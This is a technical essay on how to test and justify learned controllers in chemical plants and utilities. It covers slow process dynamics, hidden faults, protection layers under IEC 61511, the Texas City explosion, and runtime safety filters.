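Plants can pool some of their experience even if their controllers differ. If the trigger is an equipment fault such as a pump trip, its rate for the calculation above can come from shared failure records like OREDA's. The probability that a controller responds badly is specific to that controller and plant, so experience elsewhere is a much poorer guide to it. Betschinske and colleagues give the same warning about experience with earlier versions of driving software, because even a small change to the software can significantly alter its behaviour.

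Small standard units are the best candidates for pooling the response as well. A water company might have 500 nearly identical dosing units, all running the same version of a learned controller. After one year without hazardous behaviour, the upper bound is 3/500, or 0.006 a year per unit. That would meet the reactor's target of 0.01, which a single unit could meet only after 300 years. But if all 500 units draw on the same river, one mild winter leaves all of them untested in cold water, and the bound is too optimistic. Units on different rivers would give better evidence, as long as the controller still counts as the same system in each place.

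### Monitoring after start-up

ISO 21448 requires developers to define, before release, how they will monitor the system in the field, because they may discover new hazards or find that their assumptions no longer hold. For highly automated cars, Reichenbächer and colleagues describe recorders that capture emergency reactions, unexpected takeovers by the driver and stops the car makes to reach a safe condition. A plant could record trips, operator overrides and handovers to the conventional controller, along with several hours of readings before each event. Many plants already keep such data, though they may not record why an operator intervened.

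Monitoring can reveal an overly optimistic estimate much faster than it can confirm a good one. Suppose the engineers expect the controller to overcool the reactor no more than once in 100 years, and it does so twice in the first 2 years. If their estimate were right, the chance of this would be about 1 in 5,000, so they would have good reason to take the controller out of service. But two years without overcooling would only put the rate below 1.5 a year.

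This makes monitoring a poor substitute for evidence before release if the first failure could kill someone. Monitoring works better if engineers introduce the controller in stages, for example by first limiting its setpoint changes to 1 °C. Early mistakes then do little harm, and each one can add a scenario to the database. But if engineers retrain the controller every year and treat each version as new, no version gets more than a year of experience at a single plant. After a year with no hazardous behaviour, they could conclude only that the rate is below 3 a year, which is 300 times the reactor's target.

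## Where do the dynamics of a continuous process break the analogy with traffic?

Developers designed scenario-based testing for conflicts between road users, which end within seconds and have little lasting effect. A continuous process responds slowly, is still affected by events from weeks earlier, and passes disturbances from one unit to the next. Testers can compensate for much of this with longer runs and more detailed scenario descriptions, but they can't specify a starting state that nobody has measured.

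### Tests that end too soon

In *Toward a Full-Stack Co-Simulation Platform for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2025), a simulated cut-in occurs 0.8 seconds after the manoeuvre starts. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) rates a scenario as safety-critical if the time to collision is under 2 seconds. A half-minute test can therefore cover the whole event.

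Plant upsets take much longer to develop than dangerous situations in traffic. Those that stop Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated plant, OperAItor, stop it 17 to 198 minutes into the run, or about 7 to 188 minutes after the first fault. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) used 48-hour runs on the Tennessee Eastman process. In one, a disturbance in the feed composition led to a pressure trip after about 6 hours.

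A stirred tank shows why. Its residence time $\tau$ is its volume divided by the flow through it. If the concentration in the feed suddenly changes and nothing reacts, the concentration $c$ in a well-mixed tank moves from its old value $c_0$ to its final value $c_\infty$ according to

$$\frac{c(t) - c_0}{c_\infty - c_0} = 1 - e^{-t/\tau}.$$

With a residence time of two hours, only 22% of the final change has occurred after 30 minutes, 63% after two hours and 95% after six. Suppose the product contains 1% of an impurity, the limit is 2.5%, and a feed change that the controller fails to correct will eventually raise the impurity to 3%. The impurity reaches 1.4% after 30 minutes and 2.3% after two hours, so the controller would pass a two-hour test even though the impurity crosses the limit 46 minutes later.

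Several vessels in a row delay the evidence further. With three such tanks in series, 0.2% of the change has reached the last one after 30 minutes, 58% after six hours and 95% after 12.6 hours.

The problem affects how long a concrete scenario runs and when testers judge the result. It is easy to fix in a simulator, where an extra simulated day takes little computing time. Checking the simulator against the plant is more expensive. Himmel, Matschek and colleagues (2023) point out in *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* that slow dynamics make experiments long and that experiments often require stopping production, which makers of bulk chemicals may be unable to afford.

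Longer runs are also insufficient if the tester judges each action separately instead of judging their combined effect over the whole run. In Alhazmi's study, language models supervised the plant's control loops, and a program simulated each proposed setpoint change or reconfiguration 6 hours ahead before allowing it. Three of the 156 supervised runs ended in a trip. In two of those, the trouble built up through a series of individually acceptable changes. One of the two began with a disturbance that the ordinary loops would have handled on their own, and ended when the interventions drained a vessel 16.5 hours into the run. The program also had no information about the true disturbance, so its forecasts could be too optimistic.

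### Starting states that nobody can read

At the start of a cut-in, the tester can measure nearly everything that affects the outcome. A plant's behaviour, however, may depend on deposits that built up over months, the age of its catalyst, or material that has collected where no instrument can detect it, so two runs with identical initial readings and the same upset can end differently.

This undermines the concrete scenario, which is supposed to be repeatable. It also makes past data less useful. Himmel and colleagues note that historical records may no longer represent a plant because of fouling, ageing, modifications or changes in how people operate it. An engineer who replays an upset from three years ago may be testing the controller on a plant that has since changed.

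Testers can treat each hidden quantity as another parameter. Four quantities at three levels each give 81 starting states for every upset, which a simulator can handle. But some combinations may be impossible, such as a fresh catalyst in a reactor whose deposits took two years to form. Simulating the preceding weeks would produce more consistent starting states, but it requires a believable model of how fast deposits form and catalysts age.

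Either approach only partly fixes the test, because the result will be conditional. For example, it might show that the controller can handle the loss of a pump as long as the heat exchanger retains 60% of its original performance. That condition then belongs in the operational design domain, and someone has to check whether the plant currently meets it. An inspection during a shutdown can establish this for that day, but the finding becomes less reliable with every week of operation.

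Batch processes are closer to traffic in this respect. Himmel and colleagues explain that these processes usually start from the same initial conditions, finish in a limited time and then repeat. The vessel's main contents do not carry over to the next batch, although deposits can.

### Faults hidden by good control

Effective feedback control can hide a growing fault, as *Hierarchical Deep Recurrent Neural Network based Method for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2020) notes. In the Tennessee Eastman process, the control system compensates for one of the standard disturbances, a change in feed temperature, so completely that *Fault Detection and Identification using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) counts it as normal operation. Such disturbances show up in the valve positions instead. When Vyas and Mercangöz made the cooling water in their plant 3 °C warmer, the column pressure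 moved by no more than 0.011 bar, but the cooling-water valve opened from 60% to 69%.

*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated reactor in which fouling gradually reduces heat transfer. The cooling valve compensates by opening further until it is fully open. After that, cooling alone can't hold the temperature, and someone has to reduce the feed.

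Suppose that a clean reactor needs its valve 40% open, that cooling is proportional to the opening times the remaining heat transfer $h$, and that fouling removes 2% of the original heat transfer each week. After $w$ weeks the valve opening is

$$u = \frac{40\%}{h} = \frac{40\%}{1 - 0.02\,w}.$$

The valve is 50% open after 10 weeks, 67% after 20 and 100% after 30, while the temperature stays on target. In week 10, an upset that needs a quarter more cooling takes the valve to 62.5%, and the controller passes the test easily. In week 26, the same upset would need the valve 104% open, so the controller fails, even though the temperature was the same at the start of both tests.

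Masking makes measures of how close a run came to failure less useful. Time to collision shrinks as a traffic conflict gets worse, but in the fouled reactor the distance between the temperature and its limit stays constant for months and then shrinks quickly. A search based on that distance would have nothing to guide it until the valve was fully open.

Most plants already record the commanded opening of each valve, so testers can score the remaining valve travel alongside the distance to each limit, and treat a cooling valve more than 90% open as a near miss. Vyas and Mercangöz include the outputs of all eight ordinary controllers in their monitoring system for this reason. However, a sticking valve may not be at its commanded position, and a learned controller may spread its compensation over several valves, none of which looks unusual by itself.

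### Upsets that come back round

Someone testing an automated car can usually leave most of the city out of a scenario, since a lorry two kilometres away will hardly affect the next ten seconds. A plant is harder to divide up because many processes return unreacted material to an earlier unit.

Suppose a reactor receives 100 kmol of fresh feed an hour and converts 70% of all the material entering it, and a column returns all the unreacted material. The recycle stream is then 43 kmol an hour, and the total flow into the reactor is 143. If an ageing catalyst lowers the conversion to 60%, the recycle stream grows by 56% to 67 kmol an hour, even with the fresh feed unchanged. The larger flow also spends less time in the reactor, which can lower the conversion further. A test of the reactor alone with a constant inflow would miss both the extra load on the column and the extra flow returning to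 the reactor.

Shared steam, cooling water and electricity connect units that exchange no material. If one unit suddenly takes more steam, the pressure may drop in all the others. The effects of responding to an upset can spread too. In September 2022, operators at a refinery near Toledo, Ohio, were handling an upset in a unit that treats naphtha, a flammable liquid. According to AIHA's *CSB* (2024), their decisions caused the liquid to overfill a vessel that normally held only vapour. When they drained it, a vapour cloud formed and ignited, and two employees died.

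Because the units of a plant are coupled, testing each one separately and adding up the results is not enough. An alternative is to simulate the whole plant, but Himmel and colleagues consider detailed physical models impractical for large plants with many integrated processes, and often too costly to maintain.

Large tanks offer a partial solution that takes less work. By the stirred-tank formula, a tank with an eight-hour residence time reduces a 30-minute change in composition to 6% of its original size. Engineers could therefore test the units on either side of such a tank separately for short upsets. A change that lasts a day still reaches 95% of its original size at the outlet, so engineers would have to test both sides together for slow upsets.

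### How many hours count as one

A plant that runs for 8,000 hours a year produces 8,000 hourly records, but each hour resembles the one before. If the effects of a disturbance take 24 hours to fade, the year contains only about 333 independent episodes (8,000/24).

This weakens the evidence from a year without failures. If the hours were independent, the 95% upper bound on the share of time spent in conditions in which the controller fails would be 3/8,000, or about 3 hours a year. With 333 episodes, the bound is 3/333, or about 72 hours a year.

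Even 333 may be too many. If the correlation $\rho$ between one hour and the next fades gradually, a standard formula gives the number of independent readings that would determine an average equally well:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}.$$

If the correlation decays exponentially with a time constant of 24 hours, $\rho$ is about 0.96 and the result is 167. More frequent readings would hardly help, because a shorter sampling interval makes successive readings correlated, as *Detection of Intermittent Faults Based on an Optimally Weighted Moving Average* (2020) notes of a stirred-tank process. Fouling stays correlated over much longer periods. If a plant cleans its heat exchangers every 30 weeks, a year of data covers fewer than two cleaning cycles.

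Traffic data are correlated as well, since cars on the same road share the same weather. But each cut-in usually involves a different driver, and a fleet encounters many cut-ins in a day.

Correlation mainly weakens measures of coverage and statistical claims based on operating hours. Engineers can correct for this by counting episodes instead of readings. They should also reserve whole weeks or cleaning cycles for testing, because if they pick hours at random, a controller may train on data from 2 p.m. and be tested on almost the same conditions at 3 p.m. In a simulator, they can create independent episodes by drawing a new starting state, including the hidden quantities, for each run. With the plant's own records, the only way to get more independent episodes is to wait or to pool data from similar plants.

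### What is easier in a plant

Testers can model a process plant using conservation of mass and energy, but no comparable law predicts whether another driver will brake. Himmel and colleagues explain that models based on such laws usually need relatively few measurements and, under suitable assumptions, can extrapolate with a high degree of certainty. Testers can therefore examine conditions that the plant has never experienced, as long as the assumptions still hold. For example, engineers can often replace the full equations with simpler linear ones near a steady state, but these may become inaccurate when a severe upset takes the process well away from that state.

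The plant's layout is also fixed, and few people can affect the process except through the control room or by opening a valve by hand. Hess and colleagues treat traffic as an open environment partly because it includes unexpected pedestrians and erratic drivers.

A process fault also usually leaves more time to respond than a traffic hazard does. In four tests, Vyas and Mercangöz's monitoring system confirmed the fault 1 to 8.5 minutes after it began. Comparing these times with their trip times suggests that a failed reflux pump leaves about 5 minutes for a response, and a slowly failing hydrogen vent more than two and a half hours. That is often enough to call an operator or try an action in a simulator first. In Alhazmi's study, each accepted action took effect 3 minutes after the decision, yet two of the four language-model configurations kept the plant within its limits in all 39 runs,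 compared with 24 for the basic control layer. A fixed table of rules did equally well, so the result is better evidence that there was time to respond than that a language model was needed. That time matters more in a plant than in a car, because shutting down a plant has its own hazards.

Utilities have fewer of these advantages. A storm can make a river muddy within hours, and a hot evening can send thousands of households to their taps at once. In Hess and colleagues' terms, a water system is a more open environment than a fenced-off chemical reactor, and so is closer to traffic. An electricity network also lacks the advantage of time, because it has to balance supply and demand from second to second. But public demand follows daily patterns that utilities record, so they can estimate how often many conditions occur, as developers of automated driving do from recorded traffic.

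### Texas City, 23 March 2005

An explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reconstructs how operators overfilled a 52-metre distillation tower during start-up. Although the accident did not involve a learned controller, it is a good test of whether a traffic-style scenario would capture an upset that develops over hours.

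The night shift began filling the tower at 2:15 a.m., then stopped and left the rest of the start-up to the day shift. A wrongly calibrated level instrument covered only part of the bottom 2.7 metres. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound. At 9:51 a.m. the day shift resumed the feed with the outlet valve closed.

| Time | Level according to the instrument | True level |
|---|---|---|
| End of the night filling | 99% of range, 2.7 m | 4 m |
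| 11:16 a.m. | 93%, 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88%, 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80%, 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78%, 2.4 m | 48 m |

Liquid overflowed from the top at 1:14 p.m., and the vapour cloud exploded six minutes later.

A traffic-style scenario would probably start from the displayed level, introduce one fault and run for some minutes. It would have missed the accident because the true starting level was higher than the displayed one and the overflow came 3 hours 23 minutes after the restart. The outcome also depended on the combination of a closed outlet, a wrong level reading, a silent alarm and a continuing feed. Pairwise tests would include all four together only by chance.

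Coupling made the last minutes worse. When the operators finally got hot liquid flowing out of the bottom at 12:59 p.m., a heat exchanger transferred some of its heat to the incoming feed. The liquid in the tower expanded and began to boil, so the level kept rising even after more was leaving than entering. A model of the tower without its heat exchanger would have overstated the benefit of draining it. The accident provides no evidence on masking, because the operators were controlling the outlet by hand. An ordinary level controller set to 50%, as the written procedure required, would have opened the valve even with the faulty reading.

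A longer scenario with the heat exchanger, several starting levels and a faulty instrument could have reproduced the overflow. The refinery also had reason to write one, because the level had risen above the instrument's range in 15 of the unit's 19 start-ups since April 2000, including the last. A database built from the start-up records would have contained this condition, though not necessarily labelled as a hazard. A controller trained on the same records could equally have learned that an overfull tower was normal.

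Conservation of mass could have exposed the hidden level. At 10:10 a.m. the control system showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving. The outflow figure was false, but the two figures still implied that the tower was gaining about 660 barrels an hour while its level reading fell. The operators saw the two flows on separate screens, and no calculation combined them. A tester can build that calculation into every scenario, a check that has no equivalent in traffic.

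Two choices made before testing, the learned controller's domain and the definition of failure, could still have hidden the danger. Many developers would exclude start-up from the domain, as in the earlier example of a reactor and column. Yet Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, had found from 15 years of data that incidents were ten times more likely during start-up than in normal operation. Testers who defined failure by the tower's documented safe limits would have recorded no violation, unless they also counted the opening of the relief valves. Those limits included no maximum level, and the pressure peaked at 4.3 bar, below the documented maximum of 4.8 bar but above the roughly 2.8 bar at which the relief valves were set to open.

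## How do trips and relief devices change what the tests must show?

An automated driving system usually performs the whole driving task. If it misjudges a cut-in, the other driver's reaction may be almost the only thing that can prevent a crash. A process controller that makes a comparable mistake normally has several protection layers around it, such as an alarm, a trip and a relief valve, which opens by itself when the pressure in a vessel passes a set value. Tests of the controller therefore have to show that it seldom triggers those layers and doesn't weaken them. They don't have to demonstrate a tiny accident rate directly, which would take thousands of years of operation.

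### What IEC 61511 lets ordinary control claim

IEC 61511, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the main standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants. Under the first edition, IEC (2003), a plant's basic process control system need not meet the same requirements as its trips if the two are separate and independent enough that the control system can't compromise the safety functions. A learned controller would normally be part of the control system, where two numerical limits apply.

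One limit is that a risk analysis may not assume the basic control system fails dangerously less often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour, or once in 11.4 years. Ed Marszal, who has contributed to the US committee on the standard since 1994, explains in a podcast from his consultancy, Kenexis, that most companies round this to once in 10 years for any control loop. He thinks the figure is pessimistic, because it implies that even a small plant with 100 loops would have ten such failures a year. But he still defends it, partly because staff can often change a loop or switch it to manual without a formal review. The lowest grade of safety function also begins at 10⁻⁵ an hour, so anyone who claims a lower rate has to design, operate and test the loop as a safety function.

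The other limit applies when a plant counts its basic control system as a safeguard. The plant may claim at most a tenfold risk reduction, which means assuming that the system fails at least one time in ten. The 2003 text required the factor to be "below 10", while the current wording, which Marszal reads out in another Kenexis episode, allows exactly 10. He gives the example of a furnace that heats liquid in tubes. If the flow drops, the control system can turn the flame down to a minimum before the trip has to put it out. The plant may count this response as a tenfold reduction, but probably not if a failure of the same control loop caused the low flow.

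Neither limit is evidence that a learned controller performs this well. An owner who enters "one dangerous failure in 10 years" in a risk analysis needs tests to support it. Supporting the tenfold credit takes much less testing, because 29 independent simulated upsets without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the controller fails in no more than 10% of such upsets.

It would be difficult to justify using a learned controller as a safety function. IEC 61511 grades safety functions by four safety integrity levels. If a plant chooses a general-purpose logic unit for the second level because of its record in earlier use, the 2003 edition requires an assessment to show, among other things, that the unit uses no artificial intelligence. In *AI and Functional safety*, Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024) expect AI inside a safety function only in rare cases. Their design for such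 cases, adapted from an ISO/IEC report, includes a simple backup that can bring the process to a safe state.

### From accidents to demands

Engineers call each occasion on which a protection layer has to act a demand. If demands occur $D$ times a year and the layers fail independently, harm occurs with the frequency

$$f = D \times P_{\text{trip}} \times P_{\text{relief}},$$

where each $P$ is the probability that the layer fails when it has to act. With one demand in 10 years, a trip that fails once in 100 demands and a relief valve that does the same, the result is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁵ events a year.

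Suppose a learned controller causes one demand a year instead. The frequency rises tenfold to 10⁻⁴, although the trip and the relief valve are as good as before. The owner could compensate with a trip that fails only once in 1,000 demands, but that would require moving from the first safety integrity level to the second.

The formula is already near its limit at one demand a year. Yokogawa's *IEC61508-Compliant Safety System* gives that rate as the upper end of the "low demand" mode, in which engineers measure a trip by its probability of failure on demand. A trip that develops a hidden fault 0.02 times a year and is tested yearly is out of order about 1% of the time. With a demand every month, the formula would predict 0.12 missed demands a year. But if staff repair the trip after the first miss, it cannot miss more than 0.02 demands a year, because each fault causes at most one miss. A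 controller that causes monthly demands makes the trip part of everyday control, so engineers have to assess the trip by its failures per hour instead.

The demand rate is a far more practical target for testing than the accident rate. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 10⁻⁵ an hour takes about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a demand caused by the controller, according to the zero-failure bound. Ten similar units could accumulate those hours in less than three and a half years, and a simulator running 1,000 times faster than the plant could do so in under two weeks. The reduction from the 30,000 years calculated earlier for severe accidents comes entirely from the protection layers, so it is only as reliable as the figures for them. The 34 years must also be representative, with realistic upsets, starting states and wear.

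Plants are also more likely to survive demands than accidents, and their operators can usually learn from them. A controller that causes one demand a year on average has a 95% chance of causing at least one within three years of service. The simulator should therefore include the trips, and the tester should normally count each trip as a failure of control even if no harm follows. The exception is an upset from which no permitted action can recover the plant, where an orderly shutdown is the correct result.

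A count alone isn't enough, because designers choose a trip for demands of a certain speed. IEC requires them to specify the expected sources of demand and how quickly the safety function must respond. Suppose the reactor in the earlier alarm example, which trips at 270 °C, becomes dangerous at 285 °C and keeps heating at the same rate for 3 minutes after the trip. In that example, the temperature rises 1 °C a minute, so it peaks at 273 °C. A learned controller that closes the cooling valve while raising the feed rate might cause a rise of 6 °C a minute. The operator would then have 2.5 minutes between alarm and trip instead of 15, and the temperature would peak at 288 °C even though the trip worked as designed.

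A controller that runs several units can also cause several demands at once, and states that are safe individually can be hazardous in combination. IEC's example is a set of relief valves that all discharge to the same flare, which burns off the released gas. A test that examines one trip at a time would miss an overloaded flare, so the tester should also record the size, speed and timing of every demand.

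### When the controller undermines its own protection

The multiplication is valid only if the cause of the demand does not also impair the protection. Suppose the controller and the trip use the same thermometer, and once in 50 years it starts to read 20 °C too low. The low reading makes the controller reduce the cooling and keeps the trip from acting. Only the relief valve is left, so this one fault adds 0.02 × 0.01, or 2 × 10⁻⁴ events a year, 20 times the original total.

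IEC therefore prohibits a controller and a safety function from sharing a device if the device's failure would upset control and create a demand on that safety function, unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. This is simple to check for a PID loop with one sensor. A learned controller may use thirty sensors, and its developers may want to include the trip's own sensors because more data can improve training. A fault in any of the thirty might then cause the controller to act wrongly. Developers can leave the trip's sensors out of the controller's inputs, or testers can simulate a fault in each shared sensor while the trip is also unable to detect the upset.

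Valve wear can cause a similar problem. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) warns that neural-network controllers trained by reinforcement learning may behave unstably, and Adelard notes that sensitivity to noise can make a learned component's output oscillate when its input is nearly constant. If such a controller keeps moving a valve back and forth, the valve wears faster. If the trip relies on the same valve to cut off the feed, the wear gradually raises $P_{\text{trip}}$. A test that measures only temperatures and pressures wouldn't detect this, but a tester can easily add up the valve's travel and compare it with the travel under the old controller.

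The process can also disable two protection layers at once. IEC asks whether the material that plugs a relief valve could also plug the trip's sensors. A controller rewarded for yield might learn to run a reactor under conditions that form more solids, which could block both the valve and the sensors. In the tests, the simulated trip and relief valve would keep working unless the model included plugging.

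Each trip interrupts production, so frequent trips also give plant staff a reason to bypass a device they regard as a nuisance. If the trip in the example is out of use for an extra 88 hours a year, or 1% of the time, its probability of failure doubles to about 2%. The effect is larger if staff bypass it when the controller is behaving badly, because that is when demands occur. IEC requires key locks or passwords on bypass switches and a specification of how staff will clear each bypass. A trial of a learned controller should therefore record bypasses as well as trips, because a fall in trips caused by bypassing could otherwise look like an improvement.

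### Harm that no trip catches

Some harms have no protection layer because no instrument detects them in time. Suppose a learned controller sets the chlorine dose at a drinking-water works. If the dose is too low, an online analyser can detect it and stop the supply. If the dose is too high for the organic matter in the water, harmful by-products may form, and the works may learn of them only from a laboratory result several days later, after people have drunk the water.

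For this kind of harm, the controller is in much the same position as a driving system. It has no trip or relief valve to prevent harm when it makes a bad decision, so its rate of bad decisions is the rate of harm. If the company tolerates one such event in 100 years, it needs 300 years of testing without one. It could reduce that by adding a layer of protection, either limiting the dose to a range that is safe for any expected water quality or storing the water until the laboratory has tested it.

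The owner therefore has to consider each hazard separately before choosing a test target. The same controller may need to meet only a modest demand-rate target for high pressure, which has a trip and a relief valve, but a much stricter one for a contaminant that nobody measures online.

### Stopping is not always safe

A protection layer needs a safe fallback state to move the process to. For an automated vehicle, Hess and colleagues call this state a minimal risk condition, and in practice it is often a stop, preferably out of traffic. Plants have more varied fallback states, and some plants have no equivalent of a stopped car.

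| System | Possible fallback | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| Automated car | Stops on the hard shoulder | Another vehicle hits it |
| Furnace | Shuts off the fuel | The restart |
| Stirred reactor | Stops the feed and keeps cooling | Unreacted material still gives off heat |
| Drinking-water works | Supplies homes from a storage tank | The tank runs empty |
| Sewage works | Keeps pumping under conventional control | Sewage overflows if the pumps stop |

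An unnecessary trip of the furnace adds risk because the furnace then has to be restarted. The operators have to purge the firebox of gas and relight the burners in sequence, and Marszal points out that they may also have to restart a reactor or a distillation column. Start-ups are dangerous, as the explosion at Texas City showed. If a restart has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a serious accident, a controller that causes one extra trip a year adds 10⁻⁵ serious accidents a year, which equals the whole risk in the first calculation above.

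Some companies therefore delay the furnace trip and rely on the minimum flame in the meantime, because the tubes may withstand a loss of flow for minutes, hours or even days. A learned controller would need to be tested in this intermediate state as well as in normal running, because it could, for example, turn the flame back up before the flow has fully returned.

A sewage works can't shut off its inflow. If pumping stops while 500 cubic metres arrive each hour, an empty storage tank of 1,500 cubic metres fills in 3 hours. In a storm that triples the inflow, a half-full tank fills in 30 minutes. The fallback therefore has to be another way of running the works, such as fixed rules that start a pump at each of several water levels. Testers have to show that those rules can take over from any state the learned controller might leave the works in, including a nearly full tank with a pump under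 repair.

The takeover can itself cause an accident. Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025), in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, treat inadequate transfer of control between people and machines as a hazard. They mention a 2010 incident at the US nuclear plant Arkansas Nuclear One, in which control-rod operation did not fully transfer from automatic to manual and power rose rapidly within about 40 seconds. Their list of unsafe transfers includes a machine that signals for help too late, a person who takes over without understanding the current state, and a person who returns control while signs of trouble remain.

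A tester can turn each of these into a scenario. The simulator could force a handover at random moments during an upset, with the operator responding after 1, 5 or 15 minutes. Tests should force switches to a PID loop in the same way. If the learned controller has the cooling valve 70% open and the standby loop starts at 40%, the changeover suddenly cuts the flow by more than 40%, assuming flow is proportional to the opening. Engineers can prevent this by making the standby loop follow the actual valve position, but a test should check that they have.

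### Limits at runtime instead of tests

Hess and colleagues would base much more of the safety argument on limits enforced while the controller is running. The simplest version of the safety filter they argue for lets the learned controller run inside a set of states proven safe and switches to a backup controller at the edge of that set.

In their example, a car moves at 6 m/s towards an obstacle 8 m away, and its controller never brakes. At its maximum deceleration of 5 m/s², the car needs $v^2/(2a)$, or 3.6 m, to stop. The filter therefore does nothing for the first 4.4 m and then brakes fully. It uses the speed, the distance and the available braking, and does not depend on why the controller failed to react.

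The same idea suits the reactor that a learned controller overcools in winter, so that unreacted material accumulates. Let $T$ be the temperature in °C and $a$ the unreacted material as a percentage of the batch. Suppose each per cent would heat the contents by 2 °C if it reacted without cooling, and the reactor becomes dangerous at 130 °C. The safe set is then

$$T + 2a \le 130 .$$

At 80 °C, the reactor may hold up to 25% unreacted material. At the edge of the set, the backup action is to stop the feed. After that, any reaction raises $T$ by as much as it lowers $2a$, and cooling can only reduce $T + 2a$, so the reactor stays in the set. This works whether cold river water, a contaminated feed or a stuck valve caused the accumulation. A high-temperature trip would act only after the material had begun to react.

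A sharp switch can make the process jump back and forth between the two controllers. Hess and colleagues describe a smoother type of filter that limits how fast the process may approach the edge. With $h = 130 - (T + 2a)$ as the remaining margin, the rule might be

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -0.1\,h ,$$

with time in minutes. With a margin of 20 °C, the sum may rise by 2 °C a minute, and with a margin of 5 °C by only 0.5 °C a minute. The filter would therefore slow the feed gradually instead of cutting it off.

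The argument for such filters is strong where a controller changes often. The proof covers the reactor and the backup action, not the neural network, so it still holds after the network is retrained, whereas earlier test results for the network do not. It also avoids a problem noted by the National Academies, which is that formal methods for certifying neural networks don't scale to large ones, so developers have to rely on testing.

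However, the filter shifts testing to the measurements and assumptions it relies on. No ordinary instrument measures the unreacted material, so the filter has to calculate it from the feed added and the heat removed. Suppose 60% of the batch is in the reactor and 35% has reacted, which leaves 25% unreacted. If the heat measurement is 10% too high, the filter calculates that 38.5% has reacted and 21.5% is left. It then calculates the sum as 123 when it is really 130. Testers have to establish how large such errors can be, how long the feed valve takes to close and whether another reaction starts below 130 °C. They also have to measure how often the filter intervenes, because a plant is of little use if its feed keeps stopping.

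Hess and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. Their guarantee assumes that engineers have already identified the hazards, defined the operational design domain and bounded the disturbances. They concede that proving the safe set may take as much effort as validating the controller, and they leave open how much testing a filter would save. The most exact method for finding the set needs exponentially more computation as the number of state variables grows. That is manageable for the two variables in this reactor example, but not for the 41 in a plant model such as OperAItor's.

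Under IEC 61511, a plant can claim a risk reduction of at most 10 for a filter that runs in the basic process control system and isn't built to the standard. This limit applies even if the proof is correct, because the computer, the sensor or the valve may still fail. To claim more, the plant has to build the filter as a safety function with its own equipment. A simple rule like the one for the reactor might qualify, but a large optimisation that a computer has to solve every second would be much harder to justify.

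### Three ways to justify an AI component

Adelard's report for the UK nuclear regulator also bases its safety claims on the system around the learned component, because Adelard considers it infeasible at present to show that an AI component is as reliable as conventional software. The report proposes three such claims, and a plant can use a different one for each hazard.

| Claim | Possible basis in a plant | What tests still have to show |
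|---|---|---|
| The system can tolerate any failure of the AI | Hard limits on every setpoint | Every permitted sequence of setpoints is safe |
| Other parts of the system prevent the harm | Trips, relief valves, filters, operators | Demands are rare, and the protection works when they occur |
| The AI removes more risk than it adds | Fewer upsets reach the trips | The total demand rate falls |

The tolerance claim suits a controller that may only move a reactor's setpoint between 78 and 82 °C. Each value in that range may be harmless, but a controller that alternates between the ends every few minutes could make the control loops beneath it oscillate. Testers can check for this by replacing the learned controller with a program that searches for harmful sequences of setpoints within the same limits. If the search finds none, that evidence doesn't depend on how the controller was trained,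 so it remains useful after retraining. The owner still needs ordinary performance tests to show that the controller is worth having because, as Adelard remarks, a random number generator within safe limits would cause no immediate hazard either.

The claim that other parts prevent the harm is closest to existing practice in plants. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) describes a learned tank-level controller that developers in the chemical industry tested because a PID controller was unsuitable. Bye thinks a nuclear plant might accept such a controller if engineers confined its inputs and outputs, tested it for its intended use and relied on backup safety systems to handle the consequences of failure. The safety claim could then rest on those conventional systems rather than on the AI. Bye also asks when a system counts as confined, given that hidden links can exist. The shared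 thermometer and the worn valve are such links, and the best way to look for them is to run tests that inject faults into the whole arrangement.

An operator is weaker protection than a trip in this argument. Adelard points out that supervision works only if the person can recognise the need to intervene and has time to reach a safe state. A plant also should not treat the AI's confidence value as the probability that its output is correct. A rule such as "call the operator below 90% confidence" would need its own tests, including cases in which the controller reports high confidence in a wrong output.

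The claim that a learned controller removes more risk than it adds fits the British legal test, which requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable. Suppose pumps fail once every 2 years and, under the existing loops, 40% of these failures lead to a trip, so the trip system faces 0.2 demands a year. With the learned controller, only 10% of failures lead to a trip, or 0.05 a year, but its own mistakes cause another 0.05. The total halves to 0.1 a year, even though the learned controller causes upsets that the existing loops never did.

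The two parts of that total need different amounts of evidence. If 30 out of 300 simulated pump failures end in a trip, the true share is probably between 7% and 14%. To show that the controller's own mistakes cause no more than 0.05 demands a year, the owner needs 60 years of operation without such a demand, either simulated or added up across plants. The owner also has to compare the demands by type, because the new ones may be faster or may involve a hazard with fewer protection layers.
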